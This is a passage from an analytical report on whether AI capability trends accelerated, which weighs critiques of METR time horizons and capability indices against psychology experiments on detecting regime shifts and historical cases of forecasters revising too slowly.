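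These errors mostly affect the newest models, so they can create a bend at the end of the curve, unlike errors that all models share. On the full set of tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5. On private tasks alone, it would be about 1.5 times, assuming that the score of Opus 4.5 hardly changes, as was the case for most models. Barry found that reasonable alternative analyses generally gave results within the published intervals, and considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis.

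In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded METR's set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the new set, the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which makes progress look more than a fifth faster. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the other 26 take. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports a colleague's warning that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

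### Why two indices can share an artefact

The ECI and the time horizon both began rising faster in 2024. Gregory Lewis disputes that they independently confirm an acceleration in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026).

Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where those models are strongest. The ECI may therefore have come to measure a somewhat different ability that was improving faster. The new benchmarks also separate models more sharply. In Lewis's calculation, their average steepness (α in the ECI formula) is about 1.5 times that of benchmarks from before 2024.

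METR's time-horizon test similarly combines 66 single-step tasks, which take a person seconds, with longer tasks that require many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on single-step tasks rises by five percentage points, but its chance of completing twenty steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%. Even if models improved steadily, their scores would therefore rise faster once they had mastered the short tasks. Lewis finds that scores did start to rise faster at about that point, when models could solve a quarter of the test.

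This account also fits WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with low steepness. But Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Benchmarks could have become steeper while AI progress really did accelerate, and the ECI formula is meant to allow for differences in steepness. Older benchmarks may also look less steep only because most models tested on them are recent and score near the maximum.

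Lewis objects more broadly that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size, so a 10-point gain at one level may not be the same improvement as a 10-point gain at another. This makes it hard to say whether a gently curving trend is really accelerating. It matters less for a sharp corner, because a smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve but can't put a corner in it. Only a scale with an abrupt join, like the one in METR's test, can do that.

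### When laboratories train on the kind of task that benchmarks use

Benchmark designers like tasks that a computer can grade, because grading is cheap and consistent. But as Kwa puts it, anything that can be graded automatically can also become a training environment. Benchmark scores can therefore accelerate without a matching acceleration in AI's performance on other work.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks in that range, all on publicly known topics. Passing an automatic test is also easier than producing usable work. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

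In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the time-horizon chart is almost uninformative. No model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the "messier", more realistic half of the tasks. Most of METR's longer tasks come from one collection, and about a third of the tasks in that collection have public solutions, which models may have memorised. Witkin also estimates that only about three people, mostly recruited through METR employees' professional networks, completed each task. He objects that METR paid them by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. However, they could also earn bonuses for speed.

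METR's published answers are stronger support for the slope than for any single horizon. Kwa accepts that other conventions for timing people could change horizons by more than a quarter. But the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would barely affect the long-run doubling time. When Barry used private tasks to test for memorisation, most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%, with Opus 4.6 the exception. On realism, Kwa and colleagues had found similar trends for messier and tidier tasks. But none of their tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and they put writing a good research paper at 9 to 15. Witkin is right that the chart doesn't show how long a job one can hand to an AI system. The objections weaken a slope measured over six years much less, but they matter more for one measured over a few months, because a handful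 of long tasks then determine the result.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responds to the Mythos result by arguing that 50% success is a low bar, that the chart covers only software, and that recent gains may owe much to tools such as code interpreters. He adds that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will not keep doing so until college. METR agrees that its results do not carry over to whole jobs, but reports similar trends at 80% success and exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points. In visual computer use, for example, Kwa gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, far more than METR has.

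Marcus also notes that the test still has plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, well within the range of METR's tasks, which makes it useful to forecasters. But it is not an independent check, because METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve. Barry found that other curves could double the 80% figure.

### Naam's evidence from inside the laboratories

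OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at the tasks their own staff give them. In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the charts are badly misleading. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than implied by either an extension of METR's chart or *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress.

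A 33-fold difference in length does not by itself imply slower growth. If it stayed constant, it would delay every milestone by five doublings without changing the slope. Part of the difference may arise because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference in speed would leave a factor of three or four to explain.

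The claim about growth matters more, and it depends heavily on the chosen success rate. OpenAI published the underlying data in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the time-horizon formula to these four numbers gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 89 days but faster than its long-run figure of 207 days. The 80% horizon from the same fit grew only from 13 to 16 minutes. The calculation is rough, especially at 80%, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

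Usage data also have a selection problem. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Success rates exaggerate progress if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, but they understate progress if researchers delegate harder work as agents improve. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that people were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, which suggests that Naam's figures may hide some of the growth. But it also found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so these successes overstate what agents can do alone.

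OpenAI's version of the ECI suggests a modest acceleration at most. It has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

### A temporary catch-up

Progress can also speed up for a while and then return to its old rate. Suppose a laboratory triples the computing power it uses for pretraining every year. It starts reinforcement learning with 1% as much and increases that thirtyfold every year. After two years, it uses the same amount for both. Reinforcement learning can't keep growing thirtyfold, because the laboratory would have to expand its entire budget almost as fast, so its growth slows to roughly that of the budget. Capability keeps the gains but then rises at the old rate. Forecasters would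 see two years of faster progress and could tell only from later models that this was a one-time gain spread over two years.

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. The history of OpenAI's models is consistent with a temporary boost from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz infers from the company's pretraining losses that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. Toby Ord suspects that the loss data contain an artefact. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A forecaster can correctly attribute faster progress to a temporary boost and still be wrong to expect a slowdown, because another boost may follow.

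A single company can also catch up with its rivals, and Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record to catching up. A company may also move to a larger type of model, which produces a jump. METR's data on internal models rule out a jump at Mythos with no change of slope, but not both together. A LessWrong user replots METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and finds that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits well, whereas METR estimates a slope 1.9 times the earlier one.

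### Checks that separate an artefact from a change

The best way to check whether saturation or modelling choices produced the bend is to repeat the analysis without the newest model, without the longest tasks and with a different success curve. If the bend disappears when one model or a few tasks are removed, the evidence for it is weak. Researchers should run old models as well as new ones on an enlarged test, so that the change of test doesn't itself create a bend.

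Comparing developers can expose a faulty scale. If the bend comes from a join in the test, each developer's curve should bend at the same score, even if some reach that score a year after others. If it comes from a new training method, each curve should bend when the developer adopts the method, whatever its score at the time. Results from developers behind the frontier can therefore help show whether a bend at the frontier is real. The comparison can't separate the two causes if all the developers adopt the method at about the same score.

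To test whether training has favoured tasks that can be graded automatically, researchers could choose a fixed set of real assignments in advance, keep it private and have skilled people judge each new model's work. This would avoid both automatic grading and the changing mix of tasks in OpenAI's data, but the skilled judges would make it cost more than an ordinary benchmark.

No analysis of existing scores can rule out a temporary catch-up, because the acceleration is real while it lasts. To check for one, forecasters need either results from later models or figures for how much computing power goes to each kind of training. Laboratories have those figures but rarely publish them.

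### Why legitimate doubts delay recognition

Each of these doubts gives an expert a good reason to wait for longer tasks, a recalculated index, data from real work or the next few models. By the time experts settle one doubt, another has often replaced it, because new models saturate the new tasks and laboratories adopt new training methods. Someone who knows the measurement tools well can nearly always name a flaw that might explain the latest result.

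In April 2026 Lee wrote that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. That was a fair reading of METR's chart, given the interval for Opus 4.6. Seven months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic's internal data found that progress there had accelerated. Doubts also spread to people who have not examined the data. Soon after Naam's article, Richard Hanania used its main chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* to question forecasts based on benchmark trends. One earlier critic of such forecasts later added "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!" to *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*.

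Doubt about a new measurement doesn't support the old forecast, because the old trend came from the same tests. Saturated tests or a weak early version of a model can hide a real acceleration as easily as a badly estimated task can produce a false one. An expert who thinks an apparent acceleration has a 40% chance of being real can immediately give it 40% weight in the forecast.

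## How individuals judge whether a trend has changed

Forecasters who give an apparent acceleration a 40% chance of being real have usually reached that number by judgement rather than calculation. Psychologists have tested such judgements and found that people sometimes react too little to signs of change and sometimes too much. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, give a business example of each error. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, and lost its dominance of the American market. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chip manufacturers moving to an X-ray-based process and shifted considerable resources to it, but the expected change in the industry never came. To find out when each error is more likely, Massey and Wu built a task in which they could calculate the right answer.

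### The urn task and the correct answer

A computer draws coloured balls one at a time, starting from an urn that contains mostly red balls. Before each draw it may switch to an urn that contains mostly blue ones, and it never switches back. Participants see the balls but not the urn. They know what both urns contain and the probability of a switch before each draw, called the hazard rate. After each ball they state the probability that the switch has happened.

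The correct answer, given by Bayes' rule, takes two steps per ball. The first allows for a switch just before the draw:

p′ = p + (1 − p) × q

Here p is the probability after the previous ball and q the hazard rate. The second step turns p′ into odds and, if the ball is blue, multiplies them by d:

new odds = d × p′ / (1 − p′)

The number d measures how precise the signal is. If the first urn is 90% red and the second is 90% blue, a blue ball is nine times as likely after the switch as before it, so d is 9. If the first is 60% red and the second is 60% blue, d is 1.5. A red ball divides the odds that the switch has happened by d.

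Suppose the hazard rate is 5%, d is 9 and the first two balls are blue. Before the first ball, the odds of a switch are 1 to 19. The first blue ball raises them to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. The chance that a switch happens just before the second draw raises this to 36%, and the second blue ball raises it to 83%. With a d of 1.5, the same two balls raise the probability to only 17%.

| Hazard rate | d | After one blue ball | After two blue balls |
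|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 7% | 17% |
| 5% | 9 | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 27% | 52% |
| 20% | 9 | 69% | 96% |

Someone who always answers 60% after two blue balls is far too high in the top row and far too low in the bottom row. Massey and Wu predicted a milder form of this error, which they call system neglect. People react mainly to the signals and give too little weight to how noisy the signals are and how often change occurs. They should therefore be most likely to overreact when change is rare and signals are noisy, and most likely to underreact when change is common and signals are precise. The hypothesis does not predict which error is more common overall.

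### Massey and Wu's three experiments

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten balls. The twelve conditions combined hazard rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% with d values of 1.5, 3 and 9. Both numbers stayed on the screen throughout, and participants earned more for more accurate answers. After a blue ball, they typically raised their probability by 8 percentage points when Bayes' rule implied 16. They underreacted in eleven of the twelve conditions.

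The raw revisions are weaker evidence for system neglect than a model fitted to all the answers. When change was most frequent and signals were most precise, participants moved 12 points where 23 were needed. When change was rarest and signals were noisiest, they moved 2 where 6 were needed. The shortfall was larger in points in the first condition, but smaller as a share of the revision needed. In the fitted model, participants treated a signal precision (d) of 1.5 as if it were about 2.1 and a d of 9 as if it were about 5.5, which shrinks a sixfold difference in precision to less than threefold.

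Random error might explain this pattern, because careless answers tend towards the middle of the scale. In the second experiment, 32 students therefore saw sequences of six balls for which the correct final answer was nearly the same in every condition. For example, the probability of a switch is 41% after three red balls followed by three blue ones if the hazard rate is 5% and the precision (d) is 1.5, and also after red, red, blue, red, blue, red if the hazard rate is 15% and d is 4. Random error should affect both cases equally, but participants gave higher probabilities when the evidence for change came from the balls than when it came from the hazard rate and the precision. Of the 32 students, 29 showed the predicted pattern in most comparisons.

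In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once the balls were more likely than not to be coming from the blue urn. Where change was rarest and signals noisiest, they first predicted blue when the chance that the urn had changed, given the evidence, was only 11%, but where change was most common and signals most precise, they waited until it was 90%. They changed their predictions 42% more often than an ideal observer would have, and got 64% of them right, compared with 69% for the ideal observer.

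People mostly underreacted when they stated probabilities and mostly overreacted when they made predictions. Massey and Wu suggest that people adjust a stated probability in small steps from their previous answer, which they can't do when the only answers are red and blue. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found a similar split in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, where participants given the same information underreacted when inferring the underlying state and overreacted when revising forecasts of future outcomes. An AI forecaster might likewise put too little probability on a change in the pace of progress and still move a predicted date too far after one impressive model.

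### How much people learn from feedback

Participants in the 2005 experiments faced a new hazard rate and a new level of noise in almost every sequence, so they had little chance to learn. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave 240 students 20 sequences each, all from one condition. After each sequence, the computer showed whether and when a switch had occurred.

Practice helped only a little. Of the 48 comparisons Li and colleagues made between conditions, 43 fitted system neglect, and 40 still did when only the last four sequences were counted. Participants earned $11.05 on average. Applying Bayes' rule would have earned them $12.95, and always answering 50% would have earned them $8.00. Over time, 55% of participants moved closer to the ideal, not significantly more than chance would produce. Participants clearly improved only in the conditions with the most precise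 signals.

Li and colleagues explain the difference with a rule of thumb. A person can come close to the correct answers by raising the probability by a fixed amount after each blue ball and adjusting it by another fixed amount after each red one. The right amounts vary greatly between conditions. After a blue ball, the best increase is 5 percentage points when the hazard rate is 2% and d is 1.5, but 58 points when the hazard rate is 20% and d is 9. Participants started with similar adjustments in every condition and had to learn the right size from feedback.

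When signals were precise, a rule that did well on one sequence would usually have done well on the others, so the feedback was useful for learning which rules were good. In noisier conditions, the rule that looked best often did so by luck. In one condition, the best rule for a particular sequence would have produced anything from a 64-cent loss to a 77-cent gain on the other sequences.

AI forecasters have worse conditions for learning than these students. Since the start of 2024 they have had only two changes in the rate of progress to learn from, and they got no definite answer afterwards about when each began. A forecaster who reacted too slowly to the first change could not know how much of the delay was due to poor judgement and how much to bad luck.

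### Neglecting noise and neglecting the hazard rate

In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the urn task with 30 participants in a brain scanner and ran two control experiments with another 60. Participants in the main experiment treated a hazard rate of 1% as if it were 3.7%, and one of 10% as if it were 6.5%. They therefore treated a tenfold difference in how often change occurs as less than a twofold one. They also treated a d of 9 as if it were 3.5.

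How well participants accounted for the hazard rate did not correlate significantly with how well they accounted for noise. Sensitivity to the hazard rate was also related to activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, while sensitivity to noise was related to activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions. If the two skills are separate, an expert who knows exactly how unreliable a benchmark is may be no better than anyone else at judging how often trends break. However, 30 participants are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

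The scans do not establish why people neglect these numbers. A reviewer of Wang and colleagues pointed out that participants could produce the same pattern by pulling each number towards the average of those used in the experiment, by avoiding extreme answers or by ignoring the numbers. Wang and colleagues replied that the matched sequences of 2005 had already addressed simple drift towards the middle. Several psychological explanations remain possible, but all of them imply that people distinguish too little between environments.

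### Conservatism and the strength of evidence

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards argued that people are conservative, meaning that they revise their beliefs in the right direction but by too little. Most later experiments found the same. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) cites a survey by Benjamin of 500 experimental treatments in 21 papers, which found that underreaction is by far the more common error.

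But those experiments rarely used weak signals. In the surveyed experiments that gave people a single signal, d was never below 1.5. Augenblick and colleagues tested 500 people on a wider range of signal strengths and found that they treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. Edwards's own data contained a hint of this. Massey and Wu note that his participants revised too much when the signals were least informative.

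The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which do little to predict the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices in betting markets for about 260,000 sporting events moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. Prices of options on the S&P 500 share index showed the same broad pattern over some 20 years, so having money at stake does not remove the bias.

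People are especially likely to undervalue a long run of unremarkable evidence. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Four heads in five flips imply a 93% probability that it favours heads. Thirty-two heads in 60 flips look almost even but imply 97%, because the probability depends on the difference between the number of heads and tails. Massey and Wu recount Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky's finding that people are more convinced by the five flips. Someone who watches AI trends in this way will notice one spectacular model and give too little weight to six models that are each slightly above the trend line.

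### Exponential growth bias

People also have trouble extending a trend whose rate has not changed. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked participants to continue an exponentially growing series, and 90% gave less than half the correct value. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* later found that showing people a longer series does not solve the problem. It describes people's answers as exponential curves with an exponent that is typically less than a fifth of the true one. At exactly a fifth, someone who sees a quantity double every year expects it to grow by 15% a year, and so to double in five years, when it would actually grow 32-fold.

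The effect of a change in growth rate is even harder to judge than exponential growth itself. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants estimated how many people an epidemic would infect. When cases grew by 26% a day, the median answer was 15,000 and the correct one was about a million. Participants also estimated how many cases people could avoid by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%. The median answer was 8,600 and the correct one was 986,330. When growth was stated as a doubling time, the median answers rose to 256,000 and 82,000, but most participants were still biased.

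Knowing that people tend to underestimate exponential growth does not prevent the bias. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the participants who had to estimate case numbers expected other people's estimates to be too low, but as a group they still underestimated the numbers.

People who track AI with fitted lines on logarithmic charts avoid much of this bias. It can return when they use intuition to judge what a steeper line means for a future date. The bias can also cause false alarms by making steady doubling look like acceleration.

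### Whether expertise helps

Massey and Wu's participants had typically taken three university courses in mathematics or statistics, but the regime-shift experiments did not test experts on trends in their own field. The evidence on expertise therefore comes from related tasks, and it is mixed.

Experience can reduce bias when people get a lot of feedback. Collins, in *Expertise and bias*, describes an experiment in which participants at first gave too little weight to how common each possibility was, but came close to the ideal over 1,600 trials. Augenblick and colleagues also found less bias among people with more experience of their task. Formal training protects against bias less reliably. In a study described by Econlib (2009), people estimated the total effect of a slightly higher annual growth rate over many years. About 90% answered too low, though experts underestimated it less.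 Yet according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the bias occurs even among people with advanced mathematical education.

Expertise can make it harder to adapt when the rules change. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* reports three experiments comparing experienced tax practitioners with students on an introductory course. New tax rules interfered with the practitioners' reasoning and their performance fell, while the students learned quickly and improved. The management scholar Erik Dane calls this rigidity cognitive entrenchment, and *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment* links it to how often experts use the same mental framework.

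The tax experiments are the closest of these to a regime change, but the practitioners knew the rules had changed and had trouble adapting, whereas a forecaster also has to notice the change. The 1,600 trials are even less like AI forecasting, where major changes in the rate of progress are years apart.

### Which condition AI tracking resembles

People tend to overreact when changes are rare and signals are noisy, and both conditions arguably apply to AI progress. The main trends held for years before they steepened in 2024, and a single record score is weak evidence of a change. On this view, the greater danger is that forecasters announce an acceleration after every impressive model.

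The opposite argument is that changes in pace have become common and that the evidence is precise when taken together. Two changes in under three years suggest that the chance of a change in any given period is high, and small surprises add up over several models. People tend to underreact in these conditions, so from the experiments we would expect late recognition.

After a trend changes, each new model is a more precise signal of the change than the one before. In the earlier example, an index rises by 14 points a year, with a new model every two months and a scatter of 2 points. If the rate doubles and each model scores exactly what the new trend predicts, the first score is about twice as likely under the new trend as under the old one, the second is 15 times as likely, and the third is more than 400 times as likely. The first model is therefore about as precise a signal as a ball from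 the noisiest urns, while the second is more precise than any ball in the experiments. System neglect predicts that people will overreact to the first model and underreact to the next two.

If the rate rises from 14 to just 18 points a year, the first three models' results are together only about twice as likely under the new trend as under the old one. The forecaster therefore faces noisy evidence for much longer, and overreaction remains the greater risk.

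The estimated hazard rate, the chance of a change at each release, depends on the starting date. Two changes in about seven years, with six releases a year, give roughly 5% per release. Counting only from the start of 2024 gives more than 10%, but that date was chosen because changes followed it. The table shows the probability that the rate of progress has changed, for three hazard rates. These probabilities hold if any change began just before the first of these models and the forecaster can rule out a level shift.

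| Hazard rate per release | 14 to 28, one model | 14 to 28, two models | 14 to 28, three models | 14 to 18, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 23% | 99% | 2% |
| 5% | 9% | 61% | over 99% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% | 77% | over 99% | 19% |

When the pace of progress doubles, the choice of hazard rate (how often trends are assumed to break) matters most after two models, about four months into the change, and is almost irrelevant after a third. For the smaller increase, it still largely determines the answer after three models. Two experts who read the same scores correctly can therefore disagree for months because they assume different hazard rates.

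### When nobody knows the hazard rate

Participants in the urn tasks knew the hazard rate, while experts have to estimate it from very few cases. If changes occur at random, observing two in seven years gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from one change every 29 years to one a year. Experts who miss modest accelerations will also count too few changes, infer that change is rare and be slower to accept the next one.

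This uncertainty makes it hard to say when an expert is biased. A participant who knows that the hazard rate is 1% and behaves as if it were 3.7% has made a mistake. But an expert whose data suggest 1%, and who knows that the estimate is poor, has good reason to move it towards a more typical value. Augenblick and colleagues' theory relies on this kind of adjustment. People who are unsure how strong a signal is sensibly assume that it is moderately strong, and so overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones.

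A hazard rate of zero is harder to defend. If the starting probability of a change is also zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the evidence. Forecasters who extend a straight line without allowing for a break in effect assume both are zero, so they can recognise a change only by abandoning their model.

Experts also do not know what the new trend would look like, while participants knew the contents of both urns and that there would be at most one sudden switch. System neglect does not seem to depend on sudden switches, since Li and colleagues cite a demand-forecasting experiment that found it with continuous change. But people may err in a different direction when they misjudge several things at once. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* shows that people who pay too little attention to several features of a problem can overreact to both weak and strong signals.

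Participants also had no stake in the old regime. Massey and Wu suggest that someone with an interest in its survival, such as a traditional retailer facing online competition, might react more slowly than someone who would profit from the change. Similarly, an expert known for forecasting slow AI progress may be slow to recognise an acceleration, and one known for predicting rapid progress may be too quick to see one. The urn experiments cannot measure the size of either effect, but professional forecasters' records offer some evidence because they contain dated revisions by people with reputations at stake.

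## How professional forecasters revised when trends changed

Professional forecasters sometimes keep using an assumption for years after data have contradicted it. The political scientist William Ascher called this "assumption drag". In *Forecasting* (1978), he examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that core assumptions affected accuracy more than the choice of method did, which means that an elaborate model does not correct for an outdated assumption.

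Ascher gives population forecasts as one example. American demographers of the 1930s had seen birth rates fall for decades and assumed that fertility would stay low. Annual births then rose from about 2.9 million in 1945 to 3.4 million in 1946 and passed 4 million in 1954, but forecasters kept the old assumption for some years after the rise began. This was reasonable at first, because couples separated by the war were having the children they had put off, and the rise could have been temporary.

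More recent evidence supports Ascher on the importance of assumptions. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) compared forecasts of German GDP with the assumptions behind them, and found that over 75% of the squared forecast errors moved together with squared errors in the assumptions. If every assumption had been correct, the typical error would have fallen from 1.52% to 1.13%. But an assumption can be wrong because of bad luck rather than because it was outdated, for example if the oil price jumps the day after the forecast appears. To find out whether forecasters are slow, researchers have to look at how they revise their forecasts.

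### The error-on-revision test

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared the average forecast error of a group with the group's latest revision:

error = a + b × revision

The error is the outcome minus the average forecast. The revision is the average forecast minus the average forecast made one period earlier for the same outcome. If the group has used all available information, its revision does not predict its error, and b is zero. If b is positive, outcomes tend to exceed the forecast after an upward revision and fall short of it after a downward one, so the group revises too little. A negative b means it revises too much.

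For professional forecasts of US inflation, b was about 1.2, meaning that when the average forecast rose by 1 percentage point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by about 1.2 points. If the average forecast rises from 2% to 3%, the best guess of the outcome is therefore 4.2%, and the group has made only about 45% of the revision it needed.

The implied delay depends on why the group moves slowly. If each forecaster revises only from time to time, about 55% leave their forecast unchanged in any quarter, and the average forecaster revises every six to seven months. After a year, 9% would still not have taken account of a given piece of news. Alternatively, everyone may revise constantly but, because their information is noisy, correctly give each new signal less than half the weight in the new forecast. Coibion and Gorodnichenko showed that both explanations produce the same positive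 b.

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) also applied the test to individual forecasters. They typically revised their forecasts too much, even though the average forecast again moved too little.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A growth rate rises by 2 points. One forecaster's private evidence suggests a rise of 6 points, and another's suggests a fall of 2. The evidence is so noisy that each should revise by only a quarter of the change it suggests, but each revises by 40%. The first raises the forecast by 2.4 points and the second lowers it by 0.8, when the right revisions were 1.5 and −0.5. Both have overreacted, yet their average forecast has risen by only 0.8 points. The errors in their evidence cancel out when it is averaged, so the averaged evidence justifies a much larger revision than either forecaster's evidence does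 alone. If both had revised correctly, the average forecast would have risen by just 0.5 points, even further short of the actual rise.

If the members of an AI forecasting panel have different evidence, the outcome will probably lie further in the direction the median forecast has just moved. But AI forecasters rely heavily on the same public scores. Errors in a shared score do not cancel out when forecasts are combined, so a panel can overreact to that score just as its members do.

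### US productivity growth after 1995

Economists now date an acceleration in US labour productivity (output per hour worked) to the mid-1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates of long-run growth that forecasters published at the time. The table gives them in per cent a year for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). The last two columns show the estimates a simple updating rule would have produced from the data then available.

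| Start of year | CBO | CEA | SPF | Slow rule | Fast rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
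| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The forecasters made most of their revision in 1999 and 2000, four or five years after the change. Leading academics were no quicker. In 1997 Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1%. Robert Gordon estimated it at 1.85% in 1999, 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

Much of the delay came from the official data, which showed no acceleration until early 1998. In January 1997 the figures showed productivity growing by 0.2% in 1995 and 0.7% in 1996, which looked like a slowdown. Two years later the figure for 1996 had been revised to 2.5%. A comprehensive revision of the national accounts in late 1999 raised estimates of past growth further, partly because statisticians had changed their methods, and forecasters raised their forecasts sharply within months.

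The updating rule separates this problem from the forecasters' caution. It is the steady form of the Kalman filter, a standard method for following a trend through noise:

new estimate = old estimate + g × (latest growth − old estimate)

The gain g determines how much of each surprise the forecaster treats as a change in the trend. The slow rule, with a gain of 0.115, closely reproduced the yearly movements of the published forecasts. At that gain, an estimate takes nearly six years to move halfway to a new trend. Under the fast rule, with a gain of 0.219, it takes less than three.

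But in January 1997, partway through the acceleration, the fast rule would have lowered the estimate to 0.8% and falsely signalled a slowdown. By 2004 the rule's estimate would have reached 3.2%, well above every published forecast, and productivity growth slowed again from about 2005.

Better data alone would not have solved the problem. When Edge and colleagues also ran the rules on the revised figures available in 2004, the slow rule's estimate rose only from 1.7% in 1995 to 1.9% in 2000. The data revisions explain why forecasters hardly changed their estimates for several years and then changed them suddenly. Noise would have kept them slow anyway, because productivity growth typically swings from year to year by about as much as the trend had shifted. The cumulative sum test takes about nine annual observations to detect a shift of that size if the economist accepts one false alarm a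 century, so the forecasters' four or five years was not a poor performance by that standard.

Forecasters took a similar time to recognise the slowdown of the 1970s. The CEA lowered its estimate of long-run growth from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Some of these delays may have been avoidable. In *Following the Trend*, Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella describe a later model that allows both long-run growth and the size of short-run swings to change. They report that it detects shifts promptly, even in the data available at the time.

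### Solar power in official energy scenarios

Noisy data cannot explain the most famous case of repeated underprediction, which is solar power. Countries report how much solar capacity they have installed, and the totals rose steeply year after year. The 2010 *World Energy Outlook*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA), projected in its main scenario that world solar capacity would reach about 180 gigawatts in 2024. The world passed that level around the beginning of 2015.

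Later editions started from the new, higher total but again showed yearly installations staying roughly level, while actual installations kept growing. In effect, the agency treated each year's unexpected installations as a one-time addition to the total and kept the same yearly rate of installation. An analyst who corrects forecasts this way can raise them every year and still be too low each time.

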